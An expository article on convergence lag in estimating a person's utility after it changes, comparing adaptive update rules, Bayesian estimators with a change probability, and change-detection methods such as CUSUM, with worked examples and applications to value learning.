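# How quickly can an estimate of someone's utility catch up after the utility changes?

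## Utility, behaviour and the delay after a change

Utility is a number that represents how much an outcome matters to a person. Nobody can measure it directly, so economists, psychologists and AI developers estimate it from what people do. When a person's utility changes, the behaviour on record still reflects the old utility, and the estimate stays wrong until enough new behaviour has been observed. How long that takes depends partly on the estimation method and partly on the person, since some choices reveal very little and some are made only once a year.

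### Choices as evidence of utility

For a person choosing between two options, A and B, let u be the utility of A minus the utility of B, so that u is positive when A matters more to them. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, an estimate could easily catch up with a reversal, because the next choice would show that the sign of u had changed.

People don't always make the same choice from the same options. The same person may order the fish on Monday and the soup on Thursday from the same menu. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that deal with this inconsistency: a branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward or utility from its actions. The econometric explanation is that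 the observer sees only part of what the person sees. On each occasion, private influences such as a craving or a headache slightly raise or lower the utility of an option, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The choice therefore looks random to the observer, with some options more likely than others, but not to the person making it.

If the private influences follow a particular, slightly lopsided bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the weighting of the coin comes out as the logistic choice rule:

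P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Here exp(−u) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −u. The chance of A is 0.5 at u = 0, 0.731 at u = 1 and 0.953 at u = 3, and it never reaches 0 or 1. Daniel McFadden worked out the rule for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

AI researchers call the same formula Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives its general form, which multiplies u by a number β. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the better option more reliably. Choices depend only on the product of β and u, so we can't tell from them whether a person has become more erratic or more indifferent. Setting β to 1, as the formula above does, amounts to choosing a unit for u and hides this ambiguity.

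Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule is too simple, because people also make systematic errors, for instance when the framing of a question sways them. But the rule makes the observer's task easier, because the observer knows exactly how choices depend on utility. A delay that appears even under these conditions is therefore not caused by a wrong theory of human choice.

The running example is a person who chooses repeatedly between A and B. At first u is +1, and the chance of choosing A is 0.731. Then u flips permanently to −1, without any announcement, and the chance of A drops to 0.269. Before the flip this person already chose B about 27% of the time, so a B just after the flip is only weak evidence of a change. Even ten choices can mislead, because with u still at +1, about 10% of ten-choice runs contain no more As than Bs.

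### Adaptive and rational estimators

An estimator is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a running estimate of utility. An *adaptive* estimator has no model of how utility changes. It moves its old estimate by a fraction of the latest error, and this fraction is the update rate, α, a number between 0 and 1. A *rational* estimator applies Bayes' rule, the standard probability rule for revising a belief given evidence, to an explicit model of how utility changes and how behaviour depends on it. The model includes the change probability, h, which is the assumed probability that utility changes between one observation and the next. "Rational" means that the reasoning from the model is correct, but the model itself may be wrong, and a badly chosen h gives poor estimates.

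Both names come from economics, where people usually wanted to estimate a future price. Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, trace adaptive expectations to John Hicks's 1939 "elasticity of expectations". In 1958, Kenneth Arrow and Marc Nerlove turned this into a rule for revising a forecast by a set fraction of the last forecast error. Phillip Cagan applied the idea to hyperinflation, Milton Friedman to household consumption and Nerlove to farming cycles. But the rule makes predictable errors. If inflation rises and stays higher, the forecast is repeatedly too low, and a forecaster who checked past errors could correct for it. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed instead that people's expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations rational.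 Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent argued for this hypothesis in the 1970s, and modern macroeconomics adopted it. The rational estimator defined above is more modest than Muth's hypothesis and closer to what Eusepi and Preston call rational learning, in which people have the right model but lack some fact about the current state of the world.

### Hearing of a change and having to infer it

A rational estimator can lag behind a change in utility, though the economic meaning of "rational" can seem to rule this out. According to Sargent's encyclopedia entry at Econlib, people with rational expectations make mistakes, but the mistakes do not persist on one side. A lag is a run of mistakes on one side, so it can look incompatible with rationality.

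Whether the estimate lags depends on what information the estimator receives. Muth noted that a forecaster can use an observable shock directly but must estimate an unobservable one from the past history of observable variables. If the observer in the running example is told that u is now −1, the estimate is correct before the next choice. An observer who sees only As and Bs needs time to distinguish a change from a chance streak, even with perfect reasoning. The claim about one-sided errors still holds, because it concerns the average over every history the model allows, including the many in which a run of Bs occurred by chance. In the histories where utility did change, the errors tend to be in one direction for a while.

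Erceg and Levin (2003), in *Imperfect credibility and inflation persistence*, modelled the American disinflation of the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought inflation down from about 10 percent to about 4. In the version of the model where households and firms know the central bank's new target, inflation reaches 4 percent within a year. In the version where they must work out whether the target has changed permanently or temporarily, about half of the fall happens in the first year, and after two years inflation is still only three quarters of the way down. People process their information efficiently in both versions. Actual forecasters also adjusted slowly. Between 1981 and 1985 they kept predicting too much inflation, and their errors averaged more than 1.5 percentage points. Erceg and Levin set the speed of learning in the model to match those forecasts, so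 the match doesn't independently test the model. But the model does show that people can make errors in the same direction for a long time without being irrational.

An observer who is told that a person has gone off A for ever may also doubt that the change will last. Similarly, Volcker announced a major shift in policy in October 1979, but the Federal Reserve cut interest rates again within months, so the public had reason to doubt that the next tightening would last.

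### Jumps, drifts and fluctuations

The flip from +1 to −1 is a sudden jump, but utility can also move in other ways. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population whose social environment drifts by a small step in every period, as when a population ages. At rare random moments, the environment also takes a shock much larger than any drift step, as after a technological breakthrough. People's values adapt to this environment and also fluctuate by small random amounts.

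A single person's u can change in the same ways. In a jump, u goes from +1 to −1 between two choices and stays there. In a steady drift, u might fall by 0.01 per choice and take 200 choices to get from +1 to −1. In a passing fluctuation, u drops to −1 for a choice or two and then returns to +1.

The best response depends on how the utility changes. After a jump, the estimate can reach the new value because that value is fixed. During a drift, the utility keeps changing, so an estimate that lags behind it will keep lagging until the drift ends. A fluctuation is usually best ignored, since an estimate that follows it is wrong both as the utility moves away and as it returns. The observer has to respond before knowing which kind of change is under way. Behaviour also varies for reasons other than a change in utility, and a few stray Bs look the same whether this noise or a brief dip in u produced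 them.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time. These changes need not mean that their values shifted, because a logistic chooser with constant utility would also answer inconsistently. A constant u of 2.75 yields the less likely answer 6 percent of the time, and a constant u of 1.4 yields it 20 percent.

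Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are more than random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. But the logistic rule predicts this even if utility is constant, since u is near zero for a difficult comparison. Their better evidence comes from fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The two models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which a constant utility doesn't explain. The effect was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), and they acknowledge that some of the shifts might be due to fatigue.

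*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a study of AI systems that remember their users, follows 1,554 sustained everyday preferences through records of real online activity. In 77 percent of them the user kept returning to the same category, and in 13 percent the interest faded. Clicks are only a loose guide to utility, and interest can fade because a person has had enough for now, not because their utility has changed. Still, stable preferences seem to be much more common than fading ones, so an estimator that treats every unusual choice as a change in utility will often be wrong.

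### Measuring the delay

Economists long lacked a good account of the period between a change and the point when beliefs catch up with it. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, a lecture on a book by Sargent, describes how researchers tried to develop a theory of such transitions by filling their models with artificial agents who gather data and re-estimate as econometricians do. In 1993, Sargent judged that they had largely failed to produce one. The problem is much smaller for one person and one u, and the delay can be measured exactly.

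*Convergence lag* is the number of observations after a change until the estimate is within a stated distance of the new value. The most common version is the *half-time*, the number of observations needed to close half the gap between the old value and the new one. In the running example, the gap is half closed when the estimate of u has fallen from +1 to 0, or the estimated chance of A from 0.731 to 0.5. Some estimators close the first half of the gap quickly and the rest slowly, so it helps to also report the number of observations needed to close 90 percent of it, which here means reaching an estimate of −0.8. Choices are partly random, so an estimator's lag varies between runs, and a single figure for it is normally an average.

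Sometimes the observer wants an alarm when the utility changes, rather than a running estimate of it. *Detection delay* is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with simulated noisy measurements whose average shifts very slightly after the 500th. With an alarm threshold of 2, the procedure detects the shift 60 measurements later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at measurement 112. A detection delay therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

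The remaining measure, *total loss*, adds up the utility the person loses because of the delay. If an assistant picks A or B for the person according to the sign of its current estimate, the person loses one unit of utility for each A picked after the flip, so twelve wrong picks lose twelve units. The loss stops once the estimate has crossed zero for good, even though the estimate may still be almost a full unit from the true value. Total loss also depends on how many decisions the assistant makes between observations. If it makes fifty decisions for every choice it observes, the total loss is fifty times what it would be with one decision per observed choice and the same half-time.

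Half-time, the 90 percent mark and detection delay are all measured in observations, so how long they last in calendar time depends on how often observations arrive. Xie and colleagues note that their 60 samples amount to two months at one sample a day and to one second at 60 samples a second. Collecting 20 observations takes four weeks if someone picks a lunch every working day, but 20 years if they pick one summer holiday a year, and their utility may well have changed again by then.

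### Why value learning meets the problem

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value, here from their behaviour, and acts on the result. The system acts after the data are collected, so the data don't reflect any change in between. According to Keswani and colleagues, the standard approach in moral domains is to collect people's preferences once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods treat preferences as static, an assumption they consider reasonable over short interactions but false in general. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. In the terms used here, a system that stops learning after data collection has an update rate of zero and an infinite lag.

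Systems that keep learning can still lag behind a change in the user. Tomašev and colleagues represent an assistant's estimate of its user as a moving average of the user's past values, which becomes outdated when the learning rate is low. *PersonaMem-v3* found an outdated-stance rate of 51.4 percent in the weakest memory system it tested, which kept retrieving facts that were on topic but out of date.

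## Adaptive estimators: closing the gap by a fixed fraction

The simplest way to keep an estimate current is to move it a little towards each new observation. In the running example, let m be the estimated chance that the person chooses A, and let y be 1 when they choose A and 0 when they choose B. After choice number t, the adaptive estimator computes

m(t+1) = m(t) + α(y(t) − m(t))

Here α is the update rate and the term in brackets is the latest error. With α = 0.1 and m at 0.731, a B lowers the estimate to 0.658 and an A raises it to 0.758. The observer needs to store only m, and can convert it to an estimate of the utility difference by inverting the logistic rule: u = ln(m / (1 − m)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

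### How fast the gap closes

Single choices push m up and down erratically, but its average path is easy to work out. Suppose m has settled at 0.731 when the utility flips. From then on y is 1 with probability p = 0.269, so p is also the average of y. Putting p in place of y and subtracting p from both sides gives

average m(t+1) − p = (1 − α) × (average m(t) − p)

Each observation therefore multiplies the average gap by 1 − α, and after n observations the gap is (1 − α)ⁿ times the original. In the example the original gap is 0.462, and with α = 0.1 it shrinks to 0.416, 0.374 and 0.337 after one, two and three observations.

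The same result follows from how the estimate weights past choices. The estimate m is a weighted average of all past choices, in which the latest has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. After n new choices, those from before the flip still have a combined weight of (1 − α)ⁿ, which is the fraction of the original gap that remains.

The average estimate closes half the gap when (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.5, or after n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α) choices. In the running example, this is also when it crosses 0.5 and the implied utility has the correct sign. This takes 2 choices for α = 0.3, 7 for α = 0.1 and 35 for α = 0.02. Closing 90 percent of the gap on the probability scale takes 7, 22 and 114 choices. That point corresponds to u = −0.78, just short of the −0.8 that marks 90 percent on the utility scale. For small α, the half-time is roughly 0.69/α and the 90 percent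 mark roughly 2.3/α, so halving the update rate doubles the lag.

The half-time doesn't depend on the size of the change, but the time until the estimate has the right sign does. If u goes from +1 to only −0.2, the new chance of A is 0.450, and with α = 0.1 the average estimate takes 17 choices to cross 0.5 instead of 7. The person still loses less utility during the longer delay. Suppose an assistant makes one pick for the person after each observed choice, based on whether m is above 0.5. On the average path, it makes 7 wrong picks after the full flip, and the person loses 7 units of utility. After the smaller change, it makes 17 wrong picks that lose 0.2 units each, for a total of 3.4.

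Individual runs can be much faster or slower than the average path. With α = 0.1, four Bs in a row take m from 0.731 to below 0.5, and the first four choices after the flip are all Bs about 29 percent of the time.

### The plain average and the sliding window

An observer could instead take the plain average of all choices so far. This is the same formula with an update rate of 1/n, where n is the number of choices, so each new choice gets less weight than the previous one did when it arrived. If utility never changes, this is sensible, because every choice is equally informative. The classical theory of such methods, which goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, also favours shrinking rates, and requires that they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1/n meet both conditions, and under suitable assumptions the estimate then converges to the true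 value. With a constant rate, the estimate usually keeps fluctuating around the true value.

The plain average catches up slowly after a change. If the observer saw N choices before the flip and has seen n since, the old choices make up N/(N + n) of the average, so that fraction of the gap remains. Half the gap remains when n = N. After 100 choices under the old utility, the average takes 100 more to cross 0.5 and 900 to close 90 percent of the gap. After 1,000 choices, it takes 1,000 and 9,000.

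The plain average is the worst case in the sense that its lag grows without limit as the history gets longer. An estimator with a very small fixed α can be slower at first, but its lag stays the same. The plain average has a longer half-time than an estimator with α = 0.02 once the history exceeds about 35 choices. Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, rule out the plain average for moving targets because, with shrinking steps, the estimate eventually moves more slowly than the target and loses track of it. Restarting the average or adjusting the step would also help, but they note that this takes extra logic, which is often undesirable in hard-wired systems.

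A sliding window takes the plain average of the last W choices. After n choices since the change, the choices from before it make up 1 − n/W of the window, so the average gap shrinks linearly and reaches zero after W choices. A fair comparison with an update rate α requires both estimates to have the same random scatter, which means W = 2/α − 1, or 19 choices when α = 0.1.

| Estimator | Choices to close half the gap | Choices to close 90 percent |
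|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 2 | 7 |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
| Window of 19 | 10 | 18 |
| α = 0.02 | 35 | 114 |
| Window of 99 | 50 | 90 |
| Plain average after 100 choices | 100 | 900 |
| Plain average after 1,000 choices | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The fixed update rate closes the first half of the gap sooner because it gives the newest choices the most weight, but the window closes the whole gap sooner because old choices drop out of it completely. The first half matters more for an assistant that only needs to know which option the person prefers. The window also requires the observer to store the last W choices.

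### Lag while utility drifts

The size of the lag during a steady drift follows from the same rule. Suppose the chance of A moves by v with every choice. Each update removes a fraction α of the gap, and the drift then adds v:

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + v

The gap stops changing when the correction equals the drift, which happens at a gap of v/α. The estimate then lags the true utility by about 1/α choices.

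In the earlier drift example, u falls by 0.01 per choice. The steady error on the utility scale is about 0.01/α, which is 0.03 for α = 0.3, 0.1 for α = 0.1 and 0.5 for α = 0.02. The estimate changes sign about 10 choices after the utility does when α = 0.1, and nearly 50 choices after when α = 0.02. The plain average never reaches a steady error, because it trails the utility by half of the total movement so far, even if the record begins when the drift does.

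Results for more general problems have the same form. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) studies an algorithm that follows a moving minimum with noisy steps of constant size, and reports that the squared error falls to a floor made up of a noise part and a drift part. The drift part is (v/(αμ))², where v is the drift per step, α is the step size and μ is the curvature of the function. For the rule used here the curvature is 1, so the drift part is (v/α)².

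*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) bounds the total squared error over a run by the sum of three terms, for the initial error, the noise and the lag behind the target. For the rule used here, the lag term is the sum of the squared movements of the target, divided by α², so one big jump adds far more than the same movement in small steps. If the chance of A falls by 0.462 evenly over 200 choices, the lag term for α = 0.1 is 0.11, which matches the squared steady error summed over those choices. If it falls by 0.462 at once, the lag term is 21, but the actual total from the (1 − α)ⁿ formula is only 1.1. The bound is therefore accurate for a steady drift and very loose for a single jump.

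Even so, the jump produces about ten times as much squared error as the drift, and the ratio for lost utility is similar. An assistant that is 10 choices late during the drift loses about half a unit in total, compared with 7 units after the jump, because it makes its wrong picks while the person hardly cares which option they get.

### The same rule in psychology, chess and machine learning

Arrow and Nerlove's forecasting rule is the formula above with a price in place of y. Psychologists know it from the Rescorla-Wagner rule of 1972, which models how animals learn that a signal such as a tone predicts an outcome such as food. After each trial, the strength of the association changes by a fraction of the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. If the food stops coming, the association fades by the same fraction on every trial, just as m does after a flip. When several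 signals appear together, the animal's expectation is the sum of their strengths, so the same error is used to update each one.

Machine learning researchers would call this rule gradient descent with a constant step size, which means repeatedly moving an estimate a short way in the direction that reduces its error fastest. If the error measure is ½(y − m)², a step size of α gives exactly the formula for m.

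The Elo system, which rates chess players, applies the rule to a quantity much like utility. After a game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, and the expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that if the expected score is a logistic function of the rating difference, the update is exactly a gradient step towards the ratings that make the observed results most likely. This is true only for the logistic function.

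The logistic choice rule has the same form, so an observer could treat A and B as players and each choice as a game between them. The estimate of u then moves by a constant times y minus the predicted chance of A. This step is proportional to the error in the predicted chance rather than to the gap in u, and because that error can't exceed 1, large changes take longer to track. A constant of 0.4 works like α = 0.1 near u = 0. With that constant, and ignoring random fluctuations, the estimate changes sign 8 choices after a flip from +1 to −1 and 11 choices after a flip from +3 to −3. The estimate m would cross 0.5 after 7 choices in both cases.

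*A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011) gives the usual range of K as 10 to 30. On the standard chess scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one, a K of 20 closes about 2.9 percent of a modest gap per game against an evenly matched, accurately rated opponent. After a sudden change in a player's strength, the rating therefore takes about 24 games to close half the gap, compared with 48 games for a K of 10 and 16 for a K of 30. But a higher K also makes ratings more volatile. Ratings with a fixed K never settle at a point, and *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) calls the best step size "a trade-off between lag and volatility".

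The lag can be long in practice. Szczecinski applied the analysis to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which uses an Elo algorithm, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged. National teams play so few matches that even a lag of a moderate number of matches lasts years.

### Targets that jump

In the doctoral thesis *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain*, Zhu (2020) simulates a target in a plane that stays still except for occasional jumps. At each step, it has a 0.05 percent chance of jumping up to 50 units in a random direction. The estimator receives the target's position with random noise in each coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and cut off at ±3. Its update rate is constant at 0.1. In the run Zhu describes, the estimate took at most 29 iterations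 after each jump to come within 2 units of the new position.

The (1 − α)ⁿ formula predicts this almost exactly. Without noise, an estimator with α = 0.1 gets within 2 units after 29 iterations for a jump of 42 units, and after 31 iterations for the largest possible jump. With α = 0.02, the largest jump would take 160 iterations. The 29-iteration recovery therefore results from the chosen update rate and doesn't show that constant-rate estimators generally recover that fast.

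Zhu's conditions are also easier than those of the running example. Zhu's noise is tiny compared with most of the jumps, whereas in the running example the standard deviation of a single choice between A and B is 0.44, almost as large as the gap of 0.462. Zhu's jumps are on average 2,000 iterations apart, so the estimate nearly always has time to recover before the next one.

If utility flips more often, the estimate may never catch up. Suppose u switches between +1 and −1 with the same probability at every choice. With α = 0.1, during the periods when the true chance of A is 0.731, m averages 0.73 if u flips every 1,000 choices on average, 0.69 if it flips every 100, and 0.57 if it flips every 10. With α = 0.01 and a flip every 10 choices on average, m averages 0.51 during those periods, and the observer would conclude that the person is almost indifferent, although the person always has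 a clear preference.

Most mathematical work on tracking assumes that the target moves only a little in any short period, as Krishnamurthy and Yin (2020) point out in *Adaptive Non-reversible Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Their analysis allows the target to make jumps of any size, which can come as fast as the algorithm adapts. They apply this analysis to inverse reinforcement learning in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2021).

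In their set-up, the observer watches agents that are still learning to maximise a reward. Each move by an agent gives the observer a noisy measurement of the reward's slope where the agent is. The observer's algorithm moves its own point in the direction of these slopes, giving more weight to measurements taken close to that point, and adds random noise. The point comes to spend more time where the reward is high, so a record of its positions reveals the shape of the reward. Because the step size μ is constant, the algorithm can follow a changing reward.

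Krishnamurthy and Yin assume that the reward jumps between a finite number of versions according to a Markov chain, so the chance of each jump depends only on the current version. The chance of a jump at each step is proportional to a small number η. They also assume that every version can be reached from every other, and that the jumps are independent of the points the agents visit. They use this model only to analyse how well the algorithm tracks the reward, not in the algorithm itself.

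They then work out what happens as the step size shrinks towards zero, and the answer depends on how η compares with μ:

- If jumps are much rarer than the algorithm's speed of adaptation (η far below μ), the reward is effectively constant.
- If jumps are much more frequent (η far above μ), the algorithm follows the average of all the versions, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the case of the person who seems indifferent.
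- If jumps are as fast as the algorithm (η of the same order as μ), the path of the observer's point approaches a "switching diffusion", a continuous random motion that at every moment follows the slope of the current version and changes course when the reward jumps.

The theorem for equally fast jumps shows that the algorithm responds to the current reward rather than to an average. But it doesn't give the number of observations the response takes, and when the jumps were equally fast in the example above (α = 0.1, with a flip every 10 choices), the estimate was still far from the truth on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) restates the theorem and mentions a newer analysis for finite amounts of data, but leaves the algorithm's rate of convergence to future work. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual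 Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops another algorithm of this kind, but its consistency theorem is also a limit result and covers only a function that stays fixed.

The method also needs far more data than one person's choices can provide. In one of Krishnamurthy's numerical examples, the observer uses ten million slope measurements from 100,000 agents to recover an unchanging reward with two parameters. Someone who picks a lunch every working day makes about 250 choices a year, and each choice shows only which option they took, not how steeply their utility rises or falls.

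## Rational estimators: why Bayesian updating is also late

A rational estimator can weight each choice by how informative it is, rather than moving by the same fraction of every error. It still lags after a change, because a single choice provides little evidence and so justifies only a small revision.

The delay is easy to calculate in the simplest version of the running example, where the observer knows that u is always +1 or −1 and that it switches between them with probability h from one choice to the next.

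### What one choice is worth

The observer's belief is a probability that u is +1. It is easier to follow as log-odds:

L = ln(probability that u is +1 / probability that u is −1)

Even odds correspond to L = 0, a 73 percent probability to L = 1 and a 99 percent probability to L = 4.6. Under Bayes' rule, each choice changes the log-odds L by the logarithm of the choice's probability if u is +1 divided by its probability if u is −1. An A therefore adds ln(0.731 / 0.269), which is exactly 1, and a B subtracts 1.

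After the flip to −1, the person chooses B 73.1 percent of the time and A 26.9 percent of the time. The log-odds therefore move towards the truth by an average of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 per choice. More generally, if the two possible values are +u and −u, each choice shifts the log-odds by u and the choice probabilities differ by tanh(u/2), so the average shift is u × tanh(u/2).

### How the change probability limits confidence

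The observer has to allow for a flip between one choice and the next. If p is the probability that u is +1 after one choice, it becomes (1 − h)p + h(1 − p) before the next. Even a probability of 1 falls to 1 − h, so the log-odds before any new choice can't exceed ln((1 − h)/h). With h = 0.01, the observer is at most 99 percent sure before the next choice that the person still prefers A, however many times the person has chosen A.

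This ceiling keeps the lag short. Dividing it by 0.462 gives roughly the number of choices the observer needs after the flip to go from maximum confidence to even odds, where the estimate of u is zero.

| Change probability h | Highest confidence before a choice | Choices to even odds, from the ceiling | Choices to even odds, average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 10 | 7 |
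| 0.001 | 99.9% | 15 | 12 |

The figures in the third column are approximate and too high for a typical run. Before the flip, stray Bs usually keep the observer a little below the ceiling. After the flip, the allowance for change keeps pulling the log-odds towards zero, which adds to the effect of the Bs. The last column includes both effects. It uses the exact updating rule but replaces the random shift from each choice with the average shift.

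With h = 0.01, the rational estimator reaches even odds after 7 choices, the same number that the adaptive estimator with α = 0.1 needs to close half the gap. But the rational estimate of u reaches −0.8 after 12 choices, while the adaptive estimate takes 23. The rational estimate gets there sooner because the observer in this example knows that u is either +1 or −1, so the estimate doesn't have to move gradually through the values in between.

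The rational estimate also moves at an uneven pace. With h = 0.01, the observer is typically about 97 percent sure of the old utility just before the flip. If the next four choices are all Bs, that confidence falls to 93, 81, 61 and then 36 percent. The first B lowers it by only 4 points because the observer already expected occasional Bs, while the fourth lowers it by 25. As with α = 0.1, four Bs in a row are enough to change the sign of the estimate.

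If utility really flips with probability h, no estimator that sees the same choices has a smaller average squared error than the Bayesian one. An observer who reacted faster to the real flip would also react more often to chance runs of Bs.

### Choosing h badly

The lag depends on the logarithm of h, so a moderately wrong value of h has a limited effect. Assuming that changes are ten times rarer adds about 5 choices to the lag, whereas cutting an adaptive estimator's update rate tenfold makes its lag about ten times as long.

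The exception is h = 0, where the model rules out change altogether. L then has no ceiling and is the number of As minus the number of Bs, if the observer started at even odds. After 100 choices under the old utility, L averages 46, which corresponds to odds of about a hundred billion billion to one. After the change, Bs have to outnumber As by 46 to bring the observer back to even odds, which takes about 100 more choices. The plain average of all choices has the same lag because it crosses 0.5 exactly when the numbers of As and Bs are equal.

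Even a tiny allowance for change makes a large difference. If h is one in a million, the ceiling is 13.8 and the observer needs at most about 30 choices to catch up, whether the old utility lasted for 100 choices or 10,000. If the model treated the person's statement that they had changed as ordinary noisy evidence, an observer with h = 0 would also give that statement almost no weight.

If h is too high, the observer gives too little weight to earlier choices. Once h exceeds 0.269, the ceiling is below 1, so a single B always outweighs everything before it and the observer just believes the latest choice. Someone who prefers A also chooses B with probability 0.269, so at that threshold a B is as easily explained by a change of utility as by chance. Observers can also learn h from the data, although one person's history may contain very few changes.

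### Noisier choices

The lag depends heavily on how much each choice reveals. Suppose u is always +0.2 or −0.2, so that the chance of choosing A is 55 or 45 percent. Each choice then shifts the log-odds by only 0.2, and most of these shifts cancel out because only 55 percent of choices point the right way. The average shift towards the truth is 0.02 per choice, compared with 0.462 when u is ±1.

For small u, tanh(u/2) is close to u/2, so the average shift is about u²/2. Halving u halves both the weight of each choice and the margin by which right choices outnumber wrong ones. An observer with the same starting confidence therefore needs about four times as many choices. Starting from 99 percent confidence, the approximation gives 10 choices for u = ±1, 38 for ±0.5 and 230 for ±0.2.

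The typical lag is much shorter than 230 choices, though. With h = 0.01 and choices this uninformative, the observer rarely gets near 99 percent confidence. At about 71 percent, the allowance for change removes as much confidence per choice as the average choice adds. If the utility changes when the observer is at that level, the average path reaches even odds after about 30 choices. The lag is shorter because the observer wasn't sure of the old utility. At 71 percent, the estimate of u is +0.08, less than half the true value of +0.2. The 230-choice lag would apply to an observer who had become 99 percent certain in some other way, for instance because the person had said they preferred A, and who from then on ignored the possibility of change.

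### When the new utility is unknown

Real observers don't know what utility will be after a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an exact method for this case. It assumes that each change draws a new value unrelated to the old one. The observer keeps a separate hypothesis for every possible "run length", the number of observations since the last change. Each hypothesis has its own estimate, based only on the data since that change.

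When a new observation arrives, the observer goes through four steps:

1. Calculate how probable the observation was under each run length.
2. Multiply the weight of each run length by that probability and by 1 − h, and increase the run length by one.
3. Give a run length of zero the weight that the other hypotheses lost, which is the fraction h of their total.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.

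The overall prediction is the weighted average of the separate predictions. After a long stable period, nearly all the weight is on one long run. A change makes that run predict badly, so weight moves to short runs and the old data lose their influence. h can also depend on the time since the last change, which would suit a person who is more likely to tire of something the longer they have had it.

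An observer who doesn't know the new utility is somewhat slower to detect the change. Suppose u was +1 and the last 11 choices contain 3 As and 8 Bs. If the only possible new value is −1, these choices favour the hypothesis that u changed just before them, over the hypothesis that u is still +1, by a factor of e⁵, or 148. If the observer considers every chance of A from 0 to 1 equally likely after a change, the factor is only 47. At 0.462 nats per choice, making up the difference takes two or three extra choices. An observer who is also unsure of the old utility needs choices from before the change to learn it.

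Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from an oil well, on share prices and on a record of mining disasters. For the well data, they assumed an average of 250 measurements between changes (h = 0.004), and the estimated run length fell to zero at points that matched the abrupt shifts between layers of rock. The predictions then became less certain, as they should when little relevant data remains. For share prices, they plotted the run length for the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975 next to events such as the start of the OPEC oil embargo. In these examples the method picks out plausible changes, but Adams and MacKay don't measure how many observations it needed to detect each one.

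Each update takes more computation as the record grows, because every past observation adds another possible run length. Dropping the run lengths whose combined probability is negligible keeps the average computation per update roughly constant.

### The fastest possible alarm

A Bayesian observer could be slow because its model is poorly chosen. The theory of change detection establishes the soonest that any method can raise an alarm after a change, given a limit on false alarms.

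If h is constant and known, the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level. Albert Shiryaev showed this in 1963, and Karunamuni and Zhang build on his result in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*. Without a value for h, there is generally no single procedure that is best for every possible time of change, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out, so theorists compare procedures by their worst case.

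Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, provided the first theory of this kind. As Xie and colleagues describe it, Lorden's measure is the average delay for the worst possible time of change and the most misleading possible history before it. If f is the false alarm rate, defined as one divided by the average time to a false alarm when nothing ever changes, then for very small f no procedure can have a delay much below

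ln(1/f) / D

Here D is the average shift in the log-odds per observation after the change, which is 0.462 in the running example. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays detection by about 5 choices, as does reducing h tenfold.

Lorden also showed that CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a procedure E. S. Page proposed in 1954, comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. In the running example, the observer keeps a tally that goes up by 1 for each B and down by 1 for each A but never below zero, and raises the alarm when the tally reaches a threshold. The floor at zero, like the ceiling on Bayesian confidence, stops the As from before the flip from building up a lead that the Bs would later have to cancel. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms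 are not rare.

In the running example, an observer with a threshold of 6 waits 1,365 choices on average for a false alarm, and after a real flip the alarm comes after 11.7 choices on average in the worst case. By Moustakides's result, no procedure with equally rare false alarms can have a shorter worst-case average delay. Lorden's formula would give 15.6, because it leaves out constant terms that still matter at this false alarm rate. A threshold of 1 raises an alarm at every B, so on average it catches the flip after 1.4 choices but also gives a false alarm every 3.7 choices.

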